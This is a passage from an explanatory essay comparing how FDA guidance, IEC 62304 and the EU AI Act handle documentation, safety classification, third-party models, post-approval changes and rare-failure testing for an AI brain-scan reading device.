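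The FDA explains in guidance what it expects the documents to contain. Guidance is not law, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company that ignores the guidance still has to convince the FDA's reviewers another way, so most companies follow it.

The agency's guidance on software documentation, final since June 2023, sets two levels of documentation. At both levels, a developer supplies a description of the software, its requirements, a risk analysis, a summary of testing and an architecture diagram showing the modules and how they connect. The enhanced level applies if a software fault could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury when safeguards are not taken into account. This level also requires the detailed design specification and the results of unit and integration tests.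 The scan reader would probably need the enhanced level because a patient can die if it misses a bleed.

An FDA draft from January 2025 deals specifically with AI. Developers would describe each model's inputs, outputs, architecture and training, and explain how they collected the data and kept test data separate. The draft gives much more attention to performance, including results for different groups of patients, how clinicians use the output, and monitoring after sale. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the FDA's expectations as four things, of which only the first is about structure: a clear account of the model's architecture, validation on representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring in use.

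The draft was still not final at the start of October 2026. The FDA had earlier listed the final version as a second-tier priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for the next twelve months.

The FDA may rely even more on behaviour when it evaluates generative AI, which produces text or images. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), which is neither draft nor final guidance, compares approving such a device to licensing a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists the ten abilities that the FDA might test, none of which concerns the model's internal structure. They include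 recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and answering consistently when someone rephrases a question.

A device's structure can still help it through review. Innolitics describes the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a device in which a language model handles the conversation while decisions follow a fixed protocol. An assessor can read the protocol, and so does not have to trust the language model as much.

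### IEC 62304 and the reasons for a lower class

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software development, comes closest among medical standards to requiring a structural justification. It was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. National committees voted down a draft second edition in 2021, and work on another draft followed.

The standard has three safety classes. Class A software cannot cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. When a developer divides a system into smaller items, each item inherits the class of the whole unless the developer documents why it should have a lower one, including how the items are kept apart so that each can have its own class.

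Suppose the scan reader is class C and has a screen that shows hospital managers how many scans it handled each day. To put the screen in class A, which requires much less paperwork, the developer has to explain why a fault in the screen cannot affect the network or the list. If the screen runs on another computer and only receives daily totals, the explanation is short. If all the parts share memory, as the tasks in Toyota's throttle software did, she will struggle to give one. She is required to make the National Research Council's independence argument, and the argument applies equally when one of the items is a neural network.

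For class C software, the developer must divide each item into units and write a detailed design for every unit. This works less well inside the network. The developer could treat the network as one unit, but the design document would then describe the network's layout and training, and a programmer could not use it to work out why the network gives a particular scan a high score.

The developer might also argue that the system belongs in a lower safety class because a radiologist reads every scan. IEC 62304 lets her count safeguards outside the software, while the FDA's 2023 guidance has her determine the level of documentation before counting any. The same software could therefore need less documentation under IEC 62304 than under the FDA guidance. The FDA's stricter approach seems safer here because the software may put a scan at the bottom of the list, causing the radiologist to read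 it hours late.

| Part | EU AI Act | FDA rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Description of how components fit together | Architecture diagram, and detailed design where a fault could kill |
| Interfaces | Part of the architecture description | Inputs, outputs and connections |
| Network layout | Reasons for key choices | Description, in the 2025 draft |
| Weights | Access as a last resort | No standard for judging their structure |
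| Training data and process | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Much the same, in the 2025 draft |
| Specification of the task | Intended purpose, and what the system optimises for | Intended use and performance targets |

### A model that the device maker cannot see

Suppose the next version of the scan reader also drafts a report in ordinary language by sending its findings to a general-purpose language model that another firm hosts. The company can test the drafts, but it cannot see the model's weights or training data, so it cannot write much of the description that Annex IV requires.

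Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the device maker and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the maker can comply. The 2026 amendments made a breach of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Article 25 also covers a company that turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general chatbot as a diagnostic tool. The original supplier must then provide documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

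Suppliers of general-purpose models must also document them under Annex XI. The annex, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the architecture, the number of parameters, and the key design choices with their rationale. Suppliers give this documentation to the authorities on request. Device makers get a shorter document under Annex XII, which includes the architecture and the number of parameters but not the reasons for the design. So the company that has to justify the scan reader may know less about the model than the regulator does.

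The FDA is considering a voluntary version of the same arrangement. Under the discussion paper, a model's developer could send the agency a confidential master file, and device makers could refer to it with permission. Innolitics reports that the file might cover the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and a promise to announce updates. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to the way a gel capsule maker tells the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company that uses it.

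The comparison works for trade secrets but not for understanding. The capsule maker knows the recipe, and a chemist at the FDA can judge whether the ingredients are safe. A model's developer can hand over every weight and still be unable to say why the model omitted a bleed from a report, and a law that forces companies to share what they know can't produce an explanation they don't have.

A master file's confidentiality would also prevent anyone outside the agency from checking the argument, whereas outsiders could check OpenAI's published sparse models. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so the device maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

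### Models that change after approval

Retraining the network after approval produces new weights that nobody has assessed. US and EU law both let developers get some changes approved in advance. In the United States, a developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes, how the company will test them and what risks they bring. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes such a plan as a way to update a device without a new application for each change it covers. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the developer has described under Annex IV.

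These plans mostly cover how the device behaves. The developer might promise to release new weights only if they miss no more bleeds than the old ones on 5,000 test scans. She does not have to show that the new network reaches its answers the same way as the old one, and usually could not.

A model bought from a supplier is harder to control because the supplier may change it without asking. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering controls on model changes ranging from internal records to approval before each change, and has asked how manufacturers should detect changes to models they do not own. Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of tests every night.

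Nightly tests would catch large changes but could easily miss small ones. Suppose an update causes a wrong answer on one scan in 1,000, and the company keeps 1,000 randomly chosen scans for testing. The chance that the update affects none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 percent. Repeating the test the next night hardly helps, because it uses the same scans. If the supplier agrees, a contract that fixes the model's version would protect the company better.

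### Who can judge the answers?

A duty to explain is useful only if the recipient can judge the explanation. The 2026 amendments show that Europe has too few people who can. Bodies that already assess medical devices may assess high-risk AI for a limited time if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply.

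Each body will be approved for particular kinds of technology. A body assessing the scan reader would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. That is better than treating all software alike, but the second code covers everything from a small network that counts cells to a very large one that interprets whole-body scans.

Smaller companies may submit the Annex IV items on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This saves a start-up a lot of work, but a bleed missed by its software does as much harm as one missed by a large company's.

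The US FDA has a similar problem when a device contains another company's model. MedTech Dive reports that both the device's developer and the FDA may find it difficult to know how such a model works. A reviewer can check that the diagram matches the product and that the stated reasons match the development records, but she has little evidence about the model itself except the test results.

### Should the law regulate performance or design?

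Many engineers and companies would say that the law should regulate performance rather than design. Patients care whether the software finds bleeds, and a performance rule protects them while leaving engineers free to choose how to build it. Design rules also become outdated. A law that required readable, hand-written rules for finding bleeds might have excluded networks that find more of them. The UN group on automated driving has accepted much of this argument.

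The main reply is that some harms are too rare for any feasible test to find. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent, so T must be at least about 3/λ. For a rate of one in a million per hour, that is about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one machine 342 years, or a thousand machines running day and night 125 days. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

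The developer has to restart the count with every new version of the network, unless she can argue that the old results still apply. If she retrained the network every month, she would need about 4,100 machines running continuously to finish one test before the next version was ready.

For the scan reader, counting scans makes more sense than counting hours. Suppose one scan in 5,000 shows an unusual kind of bleed, and the company claims its software misses fewer than 1 percent of them. To support that claim, it would need about 300 such scans without a miss, and finding them would mean going through about 1.5 million ordinary scans. Searching hospital archives would be much cheaper, but it would find only the bleeds that a doctor recognised. The test would then leave out the bleeds that doctors overlook, which are the ones for which the software would be most useful.

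Supporters of performance rules can correctly answer that design rules do not produce a failure rate either, so structural evidence cannot replace the missing hours. But it can rule out some failures altogether, for example by showing that no fault in the managers' screen can delete a scan from the list. Neither kind of rule gives a regulator much confidence about the network's own mistakes in very rare cases.

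The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted, though its clients would also save money on studies. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, notes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. It also points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain how developers should set the design requirements from which they derive a test's pass mark.

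Hospitals can accumulate 3 million hours of use far faster than a laboratory can, but the failures would then happen to patients. If the true failure rate were ten times the target, about 30 failures would occur in those hours. An attentive company would notice the problem after the first few, provided somebody recognised them as failures. A failure can go unrecognised when the software ranks a scan with a small bleed as normal and the radiologist also misses the bleed, because the hospital then records the software's result as correct.
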